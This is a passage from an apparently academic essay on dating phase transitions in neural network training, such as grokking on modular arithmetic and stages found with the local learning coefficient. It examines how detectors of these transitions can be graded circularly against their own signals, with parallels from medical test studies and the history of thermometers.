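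The slow cleanup that He and colleagues describe would be dated closer to the completion of the behavioural change, while the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues describe starts closer to its onset. A detector that fires "before cleanup" could therefore fire well before the jump in accuracy or thousands of steps after it.

Accuracy alone is also a poor way to date the transition in He and colleagues' network. The network adds together the representations of its two inputs, so it gives the same output for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. With 75% of all pairs in the training set, most test pairs are training pairs in reverse order. Test accuracy therefore reached about 70% by the end of memorisation, while the network still failed on every pair that was new in both orders. A 50% threshold would place the midpoint of generalisation in the memorisation stage.

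Mehendale and Chopra interpret the rise in excluded loss as the removal of memorised components, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup. But Nanda and colleagues place that rise in the earlier phase, circuit formation.

Both readings fit how excluded loss works. It rises only if the memorised answers have weakened, and the rise also means that the network now relies on the circuit. Nanda and colleagues calculate it by removing waves across the inputs, whereas Mehendale and Chopra remove waves across the possible answers. Reporting when excluded loss rises is safer than dating a phase named after one interpretation of the rise.

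### The gap depends on the task

The gap between mechanistic and behavioural dates on modular addition does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to classify whether two whole numbers have the same parity. In one example run, the network fitted its training set by epoch 375 and first reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Lin and Wang adapted restricted loss to this task and found that it began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did.

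Both points are onsets, so the choice of landmark doesn't explain why the gap is so small. Part of the reason may be that the adapted measure is less sensitive than the original. Two other measures that change before generalisation on related tasks were no better here. The rate of weight change levelled off early in training, and the growth of useful features changed at about the same time as test loss. Yet from about epoch 5,000, brief changes in weight decay began to shift when the networks generalised in an orderly way, which suggests that the networks were still changing internally.

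A detector based on restricted loss could therefore give long warning on modular addition and almost none on this task, so its lead time would depend as much on the task as on the detector.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tracked a measure that doesn't depend on knowing the circuit. They projected the activity just before a network's final layer onto random dimensions, and counted the fewest dimensions needed for flat boundaries to separate examples with different answers at least half the time. A smaller number means the network has organised its examples more clearly.

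This number fell gradually throughout training on modular addition, combining permutations, and finding the parity of three bits hidden among forty. Depending on the task and the type of network, about 5% to 50% of its total decrease on test examples, and about 20% to 80% on training examples, came before grokking began, when test accuracy starts to rise. It also gives no clear onset, because it starts to fall before the network has fitted its training data.

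In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the measure moved in the wrong direction. The network started with weights more than four times their normal size and trained on only 1,000 images. Test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, and accuracy alone would have dated the transition as usual. But the examples became harder to separate during the delay. Chou and colleagues conclude that the training recipe first damaged the network's representation and that the delay was not genuine grokking. With normal starting weights and more data, both the damage and the delay disappeared.

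### A language model: structure before grammar

Mechanistic and behavioural dates can also differ in language models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studies BERT, a masked language model that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. Early in training, its loss falls steeply, and during this fall some of its attention heads start to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The paper calls this pattern syntactic attention structure and scores it by how well attention picks out those links.

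The attention-based score rises suddenly and then levels off, while the loss keeps falling steeply. During this later part of the fall, the model becomes able to judge grammar correctly on difficult examples. A date based on attention is therefore earlier than one based on grammatical judgements, though both fall within what looks like a single drop in the loss. An analyst who used only the loss would have to give both changes the same date or unknowingly date only one of them.

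The order is consistent with the paper's view that the grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but it can't prove this alone, because something else in training could have produced both. A measure of the complexity of the model's function also changes at both points, so it wouldn't identify just one of them as the transition.

### Which gaps are real?

Two dates for a transition can differ because they mark different points on the same curve or because the measurements are imprecise. They can also differ because they refer to different events, and only then is there a disagreement about what happened in the network.

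The choice of landmark explains many of the gaps on modular addition. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, for example, the second fall in effective rank reaches its steepest point about 2,800 steps after it starts. The starting level also affects how much of the change appears complete. By the 95% crossing, 37% of the second fall has happened, but the share rises to 68% if the analyst also counts the earlier fall caused by shrinking random weights. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared 37% from one study with 68% from another would mistake a difference in starting level for a difference between networks.

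Measurement noise is easier to estimate. Mehendale and Chopra's dates vary by several hundred steps between random starts, but averaging over 29 runs reduces the uncertainty. For example, a standard deviation of 647 steps leaves the average uncertain by about 120 steps. The midpoints of restricted and excluded loss are 940 steps apart on average. The uncertainty in that gap would be only about 240 steps even if the two dates always varied in opposite directions, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to the random starts.

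Checkpoint spacing affects the gap between two measures less than the date of either one, because measures taken from the same checkpoints tend to be late by similar amounts. But checkpoints 250 steps apart are too coarse to order the midpoints of excluded loss and accuracy, which are 34 steps apart, or the midpoint of restricted loss and the start of the second fall in rank, which are 78 steps apart. The three direction counts that fall earliest are within 216 steps of one another, which is also too close to rank them with confidence.

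Smoothing affects the dates for effective rank. Mehendale and Chopra average each value with the two before it and the two after it, then find the start and the steepest point of the fall. In tests on artificial curves, this method located the steepest point of a gradual fall exactly but placed that of a sudden fall 500 steps early. The real delay between the 95% crossing and the fastest fall in rank could therefore be longer than 905 steps but is unlikely to be much shorter.

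The start of the rank's fall is less certain. If the real drop were sudden, the same smoothing could make it appear to start 750 steps early, which is nearly all of its 828-step lead over the accuracy midpoint. The drop is gradual, so the actual error is probably smaller, but the data don't firmly establish that the rank starts to fall before accuracy reaches its midpoint.

Several gaps remain after allowing for noise and the choice of landmarks. In one run, excluded loss starts to rise 8,000 epochs before test loss starts to fall, and no reasonable redrawing of Nanda and colleagues' boundaries would close that gap. Effective rank falls fastest about 2,000 steps after the middle of the rise in accuracy. When Mehendale and Chopra checked the position of this fastest fall on 15 new runs after fixing their method, it came 850 steps after the 95% crossing, compared with 964 in the 14 original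 runs. The embedding also narrows about 770 to 980 steps later than the other three matrices under the same rule, so here the disagreement is between parts of one network rather than between behaviour and mechanism.

The embedding's rank also settled at least 10,000 steps after generalisation at every tolerance Truong tried. The 50-epoch gap in Lin and Wang's parity task is more doubtful, because a slightly different rule for when a loss "begins to fall" could eliminate or reverse it.

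## When is a detector being graded against itself?

When two dates for a transition are close together, that is weaker evidence that both are accurate if they come from related measurements, which can be wrong in the same way. In the extreme case, the detector's own signal supplies the reference date. For example, an analyst might date grokking by the steepest fall in effective rank, and then grade a detector that fires when effective rank falls. The detector would score well even if effective rank had little to do with when the network generalised.

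Milder forms of circularity are harder to notice. A detector and its reference can share inputs, or the analyst can build the reference already knowing the final network. The analyst can also choose thresholds or runs based on the same data later used to grade the detector. In the mildest form, researchers draw a boundary first and then look for other changes that match it. Hoogland and colleagues' study of small transformers helps distinguish these forms because they explain how they drew their boundaries and how they looked for matches.

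### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC is low when the loss surface is degenerate, meaning that the weights can change in many ways without much effect on the loss.

The exact definition uses volume. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As ε shrinks,

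V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Here c is a constant and λ is the LLC. If a network had two weights and its loss were w₁² + w₂², these low-loss weights would fill a disc with an area proportional to ε, so the LLC would be 1. If the loss were w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, the area would be proportional to √ε and the LLC would be ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the area a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second.

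Nobody can measure this volume directly for millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, the computer takes many small steps that combine the downhill direction, random noise and a pull back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss while sampling − loss at the checkpoint)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the loss guides the steps. On a degenerate surface the steps raise the loss only a little, so the estimate is low. For the language model, nβ was about 21.7, so an average rise of 2 in the loss would give an estimate of about 43.

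The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network mid-training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they call the reason an open problem. The curve is usable, but it is less clear what it measures before training has settled.

### From a curve to stage boundaries

To find the stages, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They place a boundary wherever this slope is zero, which happens at peaks, troughs and level stretches. Where the slope comes close to zero without reaching it, they place a boundary at the closest point if the slope there is below a chosen tolerance.

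They say the result is sensitive to the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the time axis is logarithmic or linear. Changing the time axis cannot move a true peak of a given smooth curve, because a slope of zero on one axis is also zero on the other. But it can change whether a small nonzero slope counts as a plateau, because the slope against the natural logarithm of time is the slope per step multiplied by the step number. An LLC that rises by 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 0.9 at step 900 and 17 at step 17,000, so with a tolerance of 1, the same slow rise could count as a plateau early in training but not late.

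Once researchers have fixed these settings, a computer can place the boundaries without further judgement. Another researcher with the same checkpoints and settings should get much the same ones. But these are boundaries in the LLC curve, and the network itself may or may not change there.

### When the detector supplies the reference

Hoogland and colleagues trained a small regression transformer as well as their language model. The regression transformer receives input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and predicts the output for a new input. Its LLC curve has boundaries at about steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000.

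They compared the LLC with two standard measures of the loss surface's curvature and reported that the curvature missed three of the four boundaries. But they defined the boundaries as plateaus in the LLC, so the LLC detects all four by definition. A researcher who defined boundaries by the curvature could have reported that the LLC missed one, because the curvature peaked at about step 20,000 while the LLC kept rising.

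The comparison still has some value because the loss also clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000. Curvature showed only one of the four boundaries, so it must have missed at least one of these two. That is a fair criticism of curvature, but the evidence for it is the loss, not the LLC.

Later work on the induction circuit could easily have the same fault. Hoogland and colleagues describe the circuit's formation using windows that begin and end at LLC boundaries, such as steps 8,500 to 17,000 for the rise in prefix matching. An LLC detector graded against the edges of those windows would get a perfect score.

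Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study of scans used to find faults in the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study graded the scans against the surgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding, so the scans had helped determine the reference.

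Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) tried to measure how much such faults matter, using 487 studies of medical tests. They compared diagnostic odds ratios, which divide the odds of a positive test in people with the disease by the odds in people without it. In the 24 studies with incorporation, the ratio was 1.4 times as high as in comparable studies without it. For a test that correctly classifies 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people, this would raise both figures to about 83%. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.4 multiplier runs from 0.7 to 2.8, which would put both figures between 77% and 87%, so the data do not firmly show that incorporation inflates accuracy on average.

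In *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016), Karch, Koch and colleagues simulated a protein test for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Doctors diagnose living patients with a set of criteria that includes this test. In the most realistic scenario, the test wrongly flagged 1,350 of 4,500 patients who did not have the disease. The full criteria wrongly flagged about 400 of the same patients, so a study using those criteria as its reference would count these 400 errors as correct results. The estimate of the test's specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears, was about 5 percentage points too high in this scenario and up to 20 points too high across all scenarios.

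The protein test is only part of the diagnosis, which also depends on symptoms and other tests, whereas the LLC is the entire reference in the curvature comparison. The modest medical figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a detector's score rises when its own signal determines the transition date.

### Two dates with the same error

Circularity can also arise when the detector and the reference are different measures that share inputs. For example, Nanda and colleagues calculate both restricted loss and excluded loss from the network's scores for each answer, using the same Fourier transform and the same key frequencies. If an analyst overlooks a frequency that the network uses, restricted loss would leave out part of the circuit and might fall later than it should. Excluded loss might also rise too late, because that part of the circuit would still be in place. The two measures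 could then give similar dates for the transition because the same omission delayed both.

Agreement between two measures can be misleading when they share a source of error. Suppose two measures date the same transition in many runs. Their dates share an error with a standard deviation of 600 steps, and each also has a separate, independent error with a standard deviation of 200 steps. A third date comes from an unrelated source whose error has a standard deviation of 600 steps.

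| Comparison | Calculation | Typical difference in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Either related measure and the true date | √(600² + 200²) | 632 |
| The two related measures | √(200² + 200²) | 283 |
| A related measure and the unrelated date | √(600² + 200² + 600²) | 872 |

The two related measures share an error, which cancels when the analyst subtracts one date from the other. They therefore seem accurate to within about 283 steps, although each typically misses the true date by more than twice that. The unrelated measure is slightly more accurate than either of them, but its date differs from theirs by three times as much as theirs differ from each other, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that it is inaccurate.

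Shared errors can also put two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose a new detector has an error of 400 steps, unrelated to the others' errors. Graded against one of the related measures, it would typically differ by √(400² + 632²), or about 748 steps. The other related measure would differ by only 283 steps and look more accurate, although its true error is 632. Medical researchers have found the same pattern. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference caused limited bias in most comparisons of two tests' sensitivity and specificity, but strong bias when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not.

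More training runs would give a more precise estimate of the 283-step difference between the two measures, but they would not reveal an error that both measures share. If both were 600 steps late in every run, that delay would cancel out of the difference.

Some of Hoogland and colleagues' measures are more closely related than others. The LLC estimate subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, and the in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so a temporary disturbance in the loss could affect both. Prefix matching depends on where an attention head attends in random sequences and does not use the loss. Agreement between the LLC and prefix matching is therefore better evidence of a transition than agreement between the LLC and the in-context learning score, although all three are computed from the same checkpoints.

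A detector and its ground truth can also share information from the end of training. If a detector uses the final network's key frequencies, as restricted loss does, its good score may not hold for a run still in progress.

### Choosing settings and runs after seeing the results

Even when a reference is independent of a detector's signal, the grade can be misleading if the analyst used the grading data to set up the test. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) calls this "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it.

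They demonstrated it with brain scans of people looking at pictures. First they used all the scans to select the points in one brain region that responded differently between conditions. Then they split the scans into a training half and a test half, and used the selected points to predict which task a person was doing and what kind of object was in the picture. Both predictions were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results were just as good when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

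When the selection was independent of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original analysis had given similar scores to a real effect and an unsupported one, so readers could not have used those scores to tell which was real.

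Of 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 had at least one circular analysis, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not think that all of those papers' main claims were wrong. A later article, *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a related form of circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies over a decade.

Studies of training detectors often test many signals on few runs, so a useless signal can look reliable by chance. Suppose an analyst tries 20 useless signals on five grokking runs, and each signal has an even chance of firing before the reference date in any run. Each signal then has a 1 in 32 chance of being early in all five. If the signals are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them will be. On five new runs, that signal's chance of being early in all five would still be 1 in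 32.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the results has a similar effect, because the analyst can pick the value that suits those runs. In the medical studies, Rutjes and colleagues found that a cutoff chosen afterwards was associated with a diagnostic odds ratio 1.3 times as high as one chosen in advance, though the interval of 0.8 to 1.9 again leaves the average effect uncertain. The effect should be largest in small studies, where a few cases can determine which threshold looks best.

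The choice of runs can matter more than the choice of threshold. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on their main parity task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Only 177 finished with at least 95% test accuracy. To qualify for the main analysis, a network also had to take at least 5,000 epochs after fitting its training data to reach 60% test accuracy, and had to go from 55% to 75% in less than 1,000 epochs. This left 105 networks, and Lin and Wang used the first 30 in order of random seed.

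These rules limit how far apart different thresholds can place the transition. If accuracy follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve from 50% to 100%, the rise from 55% to 75% takes as long as the rise from 75% to 95%. Every selected network must therefore go from 55% to 95% in less than 2,000 epochs, after a plateau of at least 5,000. A network that took 3,000 epochs to go from 55% to 75% would cross 55% and 95% about 6,000 epochs apart, but the rules exclude it. These runs therefore can't show that the threshold hardly affects the date, because the selection rules already limit its effect.

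On a second task, Lin and Wang kept 24 of 508 networks and also required that accuracy not fall at any evaluation between first reaching 60% and reaching 99%. In these runs, the first crossing of a 90% threshold is also the lasting one, so researchers could not use them to find out how often the two dates differ.

Lin and Wang had good reason to use these rules, since they needed a long plateau and a clear date to measure how brief changes in weight decay during the plateau shifted the date of generalisation. They also found the same general pattern in 16 unscreened modular addition networks, which suggests that their main finding doesn't depend on the selection. Treating the selected runs as a fair sample for grading a detector would be a problem, though, because 72 of the 177 networks that generalised failed the other criteria, and these may be the ones whose transitions are hardest to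 date.

Medical studies that compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers have the same weakness, because they leave out the difficult cases in between. Rutjes and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 4.9 times as high in such studies as in studies without this design, the largest effect they measured. However, only five studies had this design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3.

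### Looking for matches after drawing the boundary

Hoogland and colleagues' main argument involves the mildest form of circularity. They used the LLC to divide each model's training into five stages, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure that coincided with each stage.

| Model | Steps | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow each token |
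| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts using word position and learns common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–17,000 (two stages) | Forms the induction circuit |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many scaling weights fall to zero |
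| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change |

Finding a change in a given stage is weak evidence by itself, because the stages cover all of training and every change must fall in one of them. Suppose researchers track 20 measures, and each changes once at a random point on the logarithmic time axis. A stage that covers a tenth of that axis would contain at least one change 88% of the time. A match at a stage boundary is less likely by chance, but if a match means falling within a window that covers 4% of the axis, the chance of at least one is still 56%.

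Some of the observed matches are much better than this. In the language model, removing the information about word position barely affected the loss until the boundary at step 900, and then began to matter. The model's predictions were also closest to simple two-token statistics at about the same boundary. Two different measures, both easy to interpret, therefore support the same date. Hoogland and colleagues also took several of their tests for the induction circuit from earlier work, so they did not invent them to fit their stages.

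Other matches are looser. Some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token before step 6,500, the start of the stage associated with that change. The sign that the regression model had learned to ignore the examples peaked slightly after step 1,000. Hoogland and colleagues say that the stages "roughly coincided" with the changes, which is fair.

Hoogland and colleagues claim that the stages are meaningful because most of them coincide with other changes. To support the different claim that the LLC accurately detects when a network changes, researchers would need a list of changes dated without the LLC, and would have to count how many of them it missed and how often it gave a false alarm. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim to have done this. They expect only large changes, such as the appearance of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in the LLC curve, and say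 that the curve may not show other interesting changes.

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the language model's last stage, yet the boundary rule split this stage further in three of five runs with different random seeds. If the LLC were a detector, these extra boundaries could be false alarms or could mark real changes that nobody has measured. The researchers draw no conclusion because the estimates are noisy late in training. Even with less noise, a search that starts from the LLC's boundaries could not establish a false-alarm rate, because whenever researchers find no matching change, they may not yet have looked at the right measure.

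The first four stages of the language model appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, as did all five stages of the regression model. This is evidence that the LLC curve has a reproducible shape, but it is weaker evidence for the interpretations of the stages, which come from a detailed study of one main run of each model.

### Can circular measures correct one another?

Some circularity may be unavoidable, since no one has access to the true date of a transition, but the history of thermometers suggests that progress is still possible. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains that to check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, early physicists had to compare its volume with its temperature, but measuring the temperature required a thermometer they already trusted.

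Chang argues that they escaped by improving their measures in rounds, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People first trusted simple instruments because these mostly agreed with the sense of touch. They then used the instruments to correct touch, for example when the same water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. Later, they used newer instruments to correct the earlier ones. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any of them was right, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

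Researchers could defend training measures in the same way. They might use the LLC to decide where to look for a circuit, then use the circuit's development to improve the LLC's smoothing or tolerance. After several rounds, both measures could be better than at the start, even though each had helped validate the other.

This defence works only if the measures can disagree when one is wrong. Touch and thermometers respond to heat in different ways, so their errors were often different. The two related measures in the earlier calculation share most of their error, so comparing them reveals little of it. Averaging their dates would reduce the typical error only from 632 steps to about 616. Averaging one of their dates with the unrelated date would reduce it to about 436, even though those two dates differ much more.

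Regnault's test can reject an unreliable instrument, but it cannot prove that a consistent one is right, because thermometers with the same fault would agree with each other. Hoogland and colleagues have some evidence that their LLC estimates are consistent. When they repeated the sampling for the regression model with different random noise, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. They also cite earlier work by Lau and colleagues, who showed that the estimator recovers the correct value at minima where that value is known from theory. That work checks the estimator independently, but it does not test the rule that turns the estimates into stage boundaries.

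The defence also requires researchers to change something when the measures disagree. If they always treat an unmatched LLC boundary as an undiscovered change, and a change without a boundary as too small to appear, no result can lead to a correction. Hoogland and colleagues avoid this by leaving the late stages open, but they have not yet used a mismatch to revise the boundary rule, so their study is better seen as the first round of such a process.

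Another defence, which is right in many cases, is that a measure can be useful in an explanation even if its grading is circular. Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain how a network moves from memorised answers to a general method, so they had to follow the frequencies that the final method uses. If they had chosen other frequencies to make the measure more independent, they would have learned about a different circuit. The evidence that the network depends on the frequencies they followed comes from deleting those frequencies, and doesn't require restricted loss to be a good detector.

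The LLC can be useful in a similar way. Researchers can calculate it without knowing how a network works, and use its boundaries to decide which checkpoints to study. If they then find a new circuit and confirm it with ablations, the circular comparison that led them to it doesn't weaken the finding. The title of Hoogland and colleagues' paper makes the stronger claim that degeneracy drives a network's development. Showing that the two change at the same time isn't enough to support that claim, and Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal test to future work.

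The defence is also weaker when an explanation depends on timing. Nanda and colleagues' account requires the circuit to start forming before test loss falls. If choosing the frequencies in hindsight made excluded loss seem to rise 1,000 epochs too early, their account would still hold, because the gap between the two events is about 8,000 epochs. But if a detector's reported lead time were only 1,000 epochs, the same error could account for all of it.

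## What evidence can check a detector independently?

A good score is stronger evidence for a detector when researchers set the reference date without using the detector's own signal. No single experiment rules out every form of circularity, so they need several kinds of check, each of which misses some errors.

### Runs on which a detector should stay silent

Negative controls can show that a signal accompanies training in general rather than the transition specifically. Fourier concentration, the concentration of a network's weights on a few frequencies, failed this test when Mehendale and Chopra found that it also rose in transformers that never grokked. It also rose in all five simple networks they trained on randomly shuffled answers, which had no rule to learn.

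In the simple networks that grokked, the alarm rule itself produced the lead. The alarm fires when the measure rises three standard deviations above its average in a baseline period at the start of training. The median lead was 10,000 steps with a baseline of 2,500 steps, 7,500 with a baseline of 5,000, and 2,500 with a baseline of 10,000. Each baseline and its lead add up to 12,500 steps, which is about when these networks reached 95% accuracy, so the alarm was firing almost as soon as the baseline ended.

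Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold on the simple networks. Only one gave an early alarm in all 15 grokking runs and no alarm on any of the five controls. It used the size of the gradient (the slope of the loss that training follows) with a 5,000-step baseline. With a 2,500-step baseline, the same signal gave false alarms on all five controls, and with a 10,000-step baseline, on three. They rightly treat the result as exploratory, because they chose this combination partly by its results on the controls. Five controls are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with no false alarms on five controls could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 52%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 35 controls with no false alarms.

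The small number of runs also limits what can be concluded about Wang and colleagues' detector. It detected 4 of 5 grokking runs but fired on 6 of 12 controls, giving 95% intervals of 28% to 99.5% for the hit rate and 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate. On 16 other runs with different random seeds (5 grokking runs and 11 controls), the same setting gave no alarms. Over both sets, it detected 4 of 10 grokking runs and fired on 6 of 23 controls. The median lead of 1,068 steps excludes alarms that came after the reference date, and including them lowers it to 574 steps.

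A control is less useful if it differs from the grokking runs in more than whether it groks. Wang and colleagues' grokking runs had a weight decay of 1 or more, and their controls generally had less. In a related comparison, the total size of the weights separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). But weight decay shrinks the weights, so the score may only reflect which setting each run used. Wang and colleagues also tested the size of the weights as an alarm. They chose thresholds that gave false alarms on half the controls in one set of runs, then applied them to another set. The size of the weights produced no alarms in the second set, while their own detector flagged three-quarters of the grokking runs, with a median lead of about 274 steps.

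Some of these controls might also have grokked with more training. Wang and colleagues stopped each of these runs by step 6,000, but in longer runs some of their networks without weight decay generalised only after step 500,000. Calling an alarm at step 4,000 false is reasonable when the transition is that far off, but the label depends on the length of the run.

Mehendale and Chopra make a better-matched comparison, between networks with the same settings and the same amount of training. At step 10,000, 12 of their 29 grokking transformers had crossed 95% accuracy and 17 had not. For the matrix leading into the hidden neurons, they counted how many of the strongest directions were needed to carry 99% of its squared strength. The count averaged 43 in the networks that had crossed and 77 in those that had not. It was 84 in the one network with the same settings that never grokked. Neither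 training time nor weight decay can explain the difference.

Even well-matched controls can't show that the reference date is right, because the analyst uses the same reference to decide which runs count as controls.

### Does the alarm follow the date from run to run?

A detector can give an early alarm in every run without responding to the transition. Mehendale and Chopra's 29 transformers crossed 95% accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. An alarm fixed at step 5,000 would have been early in all 29 runs, with an average lead of about 6,900 steps. To rule this out, researchers need to compare runs with different transition times and check whether the alarm comes later when the transition does.

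The steepest fall in effective rank passes this test. Its timing has a correlation of 0.99 with that of the 95% crossing, and when the crossing comes 1,000 steps later, the fall comes about 1,020 steps later. The gap between the fall and the crossing varied by about 506 steps from run to run, while the gap between the fall and memorisation varied by about 4,234. So the fall tracks generalisation rather than memorisation or a fixed schedule. However, it usually comes after the crossing, so it is no use as a warning.

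This check works only if the dates vary enough between runs. In Mehendale and Chopra's simple networks, the dates of the 95% crossing had a standard deviation of only about 300 steps, less than the 500-step gap between log entries, so we cannot tell from these runs whether a signal tracks the date. The check also cannot detect a constant error, because the correlation would be the same if the reference date were 600 steps late in every run.

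Xu reports a close relationship that is much weaker evidence than it looks. On the command-translation task, the detector's lead time grew with the grokking date t according to

lead ≈ 0.149 × t^1.18

The fit has an R² of 0.99 across 11 runs, but the lead is the grokking step minus the alarm step, so the grokking step appears on both sides of the comparison. An alarm that always fired at step 900 would produce nearly the same result. Xu's earliest run grokked at about step 1,700 and the latest at about step 115,000, so this alarm would give them leads of 800 and 114,100 steps. A power law through those two points also has an exponent of about 1.18. The formula also can't hold for runs that grok after about step 39,000, because it gives them a lead longer than all the training before grokking.

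A fairer test would plot when each run's alarm fired against when that run grokked. The runs should also share a learning rate, since a lower rate slows down almost everything in training and can make unrelated events appear correlated. Mehendale and Chopra's correlation is more convincing because their 29 transformers differ only in their random seeds.

### An early signal that barely predicts the date

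A second signal usually comes before grokking but doesn't track it, which is the opposite weakness from effective rank. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 two-layer transformers on nine tasks. Three were multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. The other six involved combining operations, such as reorderings of five objects.

The signal measures how closely a network's neurons match. For each neuron, Sivasankar averages the activity over all inputs that share an answer, then finds the wave-like pattern that best fits how this average changes from answer to answer. The score is the share of neurons with the same best-fitting pattern, rescaled so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means all neurons share the pattern. A network counts as synchronised once its score has stayed at or above 0.5 for 500 steps.

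Of the 180 networks, 179 grokked. On average, synchronisation came 1,960 steps before grokking for multiplication modulo 59, 1,237 steps before it for modulo 97 and 405 steps before it for modulo 113. All 179 networks also memorised their training data before grokking, and in every task memorisation had a longer average lead than synchronisation. A long lead is not enough to validate a detector, because by that measure training accuracy would be better than synchronisation, even though networks that never grok also memorise.

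Synchronisation is also a poor predictor of when a particular network will grok. The rank correlation between the synchronisation and grokking dates was only 0.18 across all nine tasks, and −0.08 for multiplication modulo 97. For that task, the standard deviation was 549 steps for the grokking date and 1,110 steps for the gap between synchronisation and grokking. Adding the average gap to the synchronisation date would therefore give errors about twice as large as always predicting the average grokking date.

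Sivasankar's main finding avoids the problem because it comes from scoring the same network with the answers in different orders. For multiplication, the patterns are easiest to see when the answers are listed as successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 give the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and multiplying by 3 always moves one place along the list. Sivasankar calculated the score with the answers in this order, in numerical order and in random orders. The power order reached the 0.5 threshold first in 59 of 60 networks. Memorisation can't explain this, because the network memorises at the same time whichever order is used for the score.

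The fixed threshold favoured the power order, because untrained networks score higher in that order. For multiplication modulo 97, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.24 in the power order and below 0.05 in numerical order. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison, requiring each reading to rise by the same amount above its own untrained level. The power order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

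Untrained networks are a better baseline than random noise for this kind of measure. On reorderings of five objects, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.40, but the limit for pure noise was only 0.08. With the noise baseline, many untrained networks would have seemed organised. An earlier version of the study made its baseline by shuffling labels, but the shuffled scores were identical apart from rounding error, so they could not be used to estimate how much the score varies by chance.

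Sivasankar has withdrawn the claims in an earlier version of the paper that synchronisation causes grokking and predicts circuit formation, and no longer relies on that version's results for modular addition. The synchronisation date that Truong cites appears to come from those results, so it is weak evidence about when the addition circuit is complete.

### New runs and rules fixed in advance

Testing a rule on new runs shows whether it works beyond the runs it was chosen to suit. Mehendale and Chopra defined their measure of the steepest fall in rank on seeds 0 to 14, and only then trained the runs with seeds 15 to 29. The fall came after the 95% crossing in 14 of the 15 new runs and at the same checkpoint in the other. The 95% interval for the average delay in the new runs, 560 to 1,140 steps, includes the average of 964 steps from the original runs. They also reported every test they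 ran on new data, including one that would not pass a stricter standard for multiple tests.

However, any error built into the measure will recur on new seeds. The smoothing that can place a sudden fall 500 steps too early would do so in both halves of the data. A detector that shares inputs with its reference would also score just as well on new seeds.

Checking a detector on new tasks is a harder test. The result from Mehendale and Chopra's simple networks held up in one version of this test. On multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113, effective rank started to fall after the accuracy crossing in all 30 runs.

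Sivasankar's results on new primes were more mixed. Sivasankar first compared answer orders in the runs modulo 97, and trained the runs modulo 59 and 113 afterwards. The power order again came first at both new primes. But modulo 113, only 12 of 20 networks synchronised between memorisation and grokking, and seven did so at or after grokking. Modulo 97, 17 of 20 had synchronised in that interval, so a researcher who had seen only those runs would have expected much more reliable warning.

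Sivasankar also reports fixing the threshold and the 500-step requirement before the main experiments and adding the equal-rise comparison later. The equal-rise result is therefore a useful check, but it still needs a fresh test.

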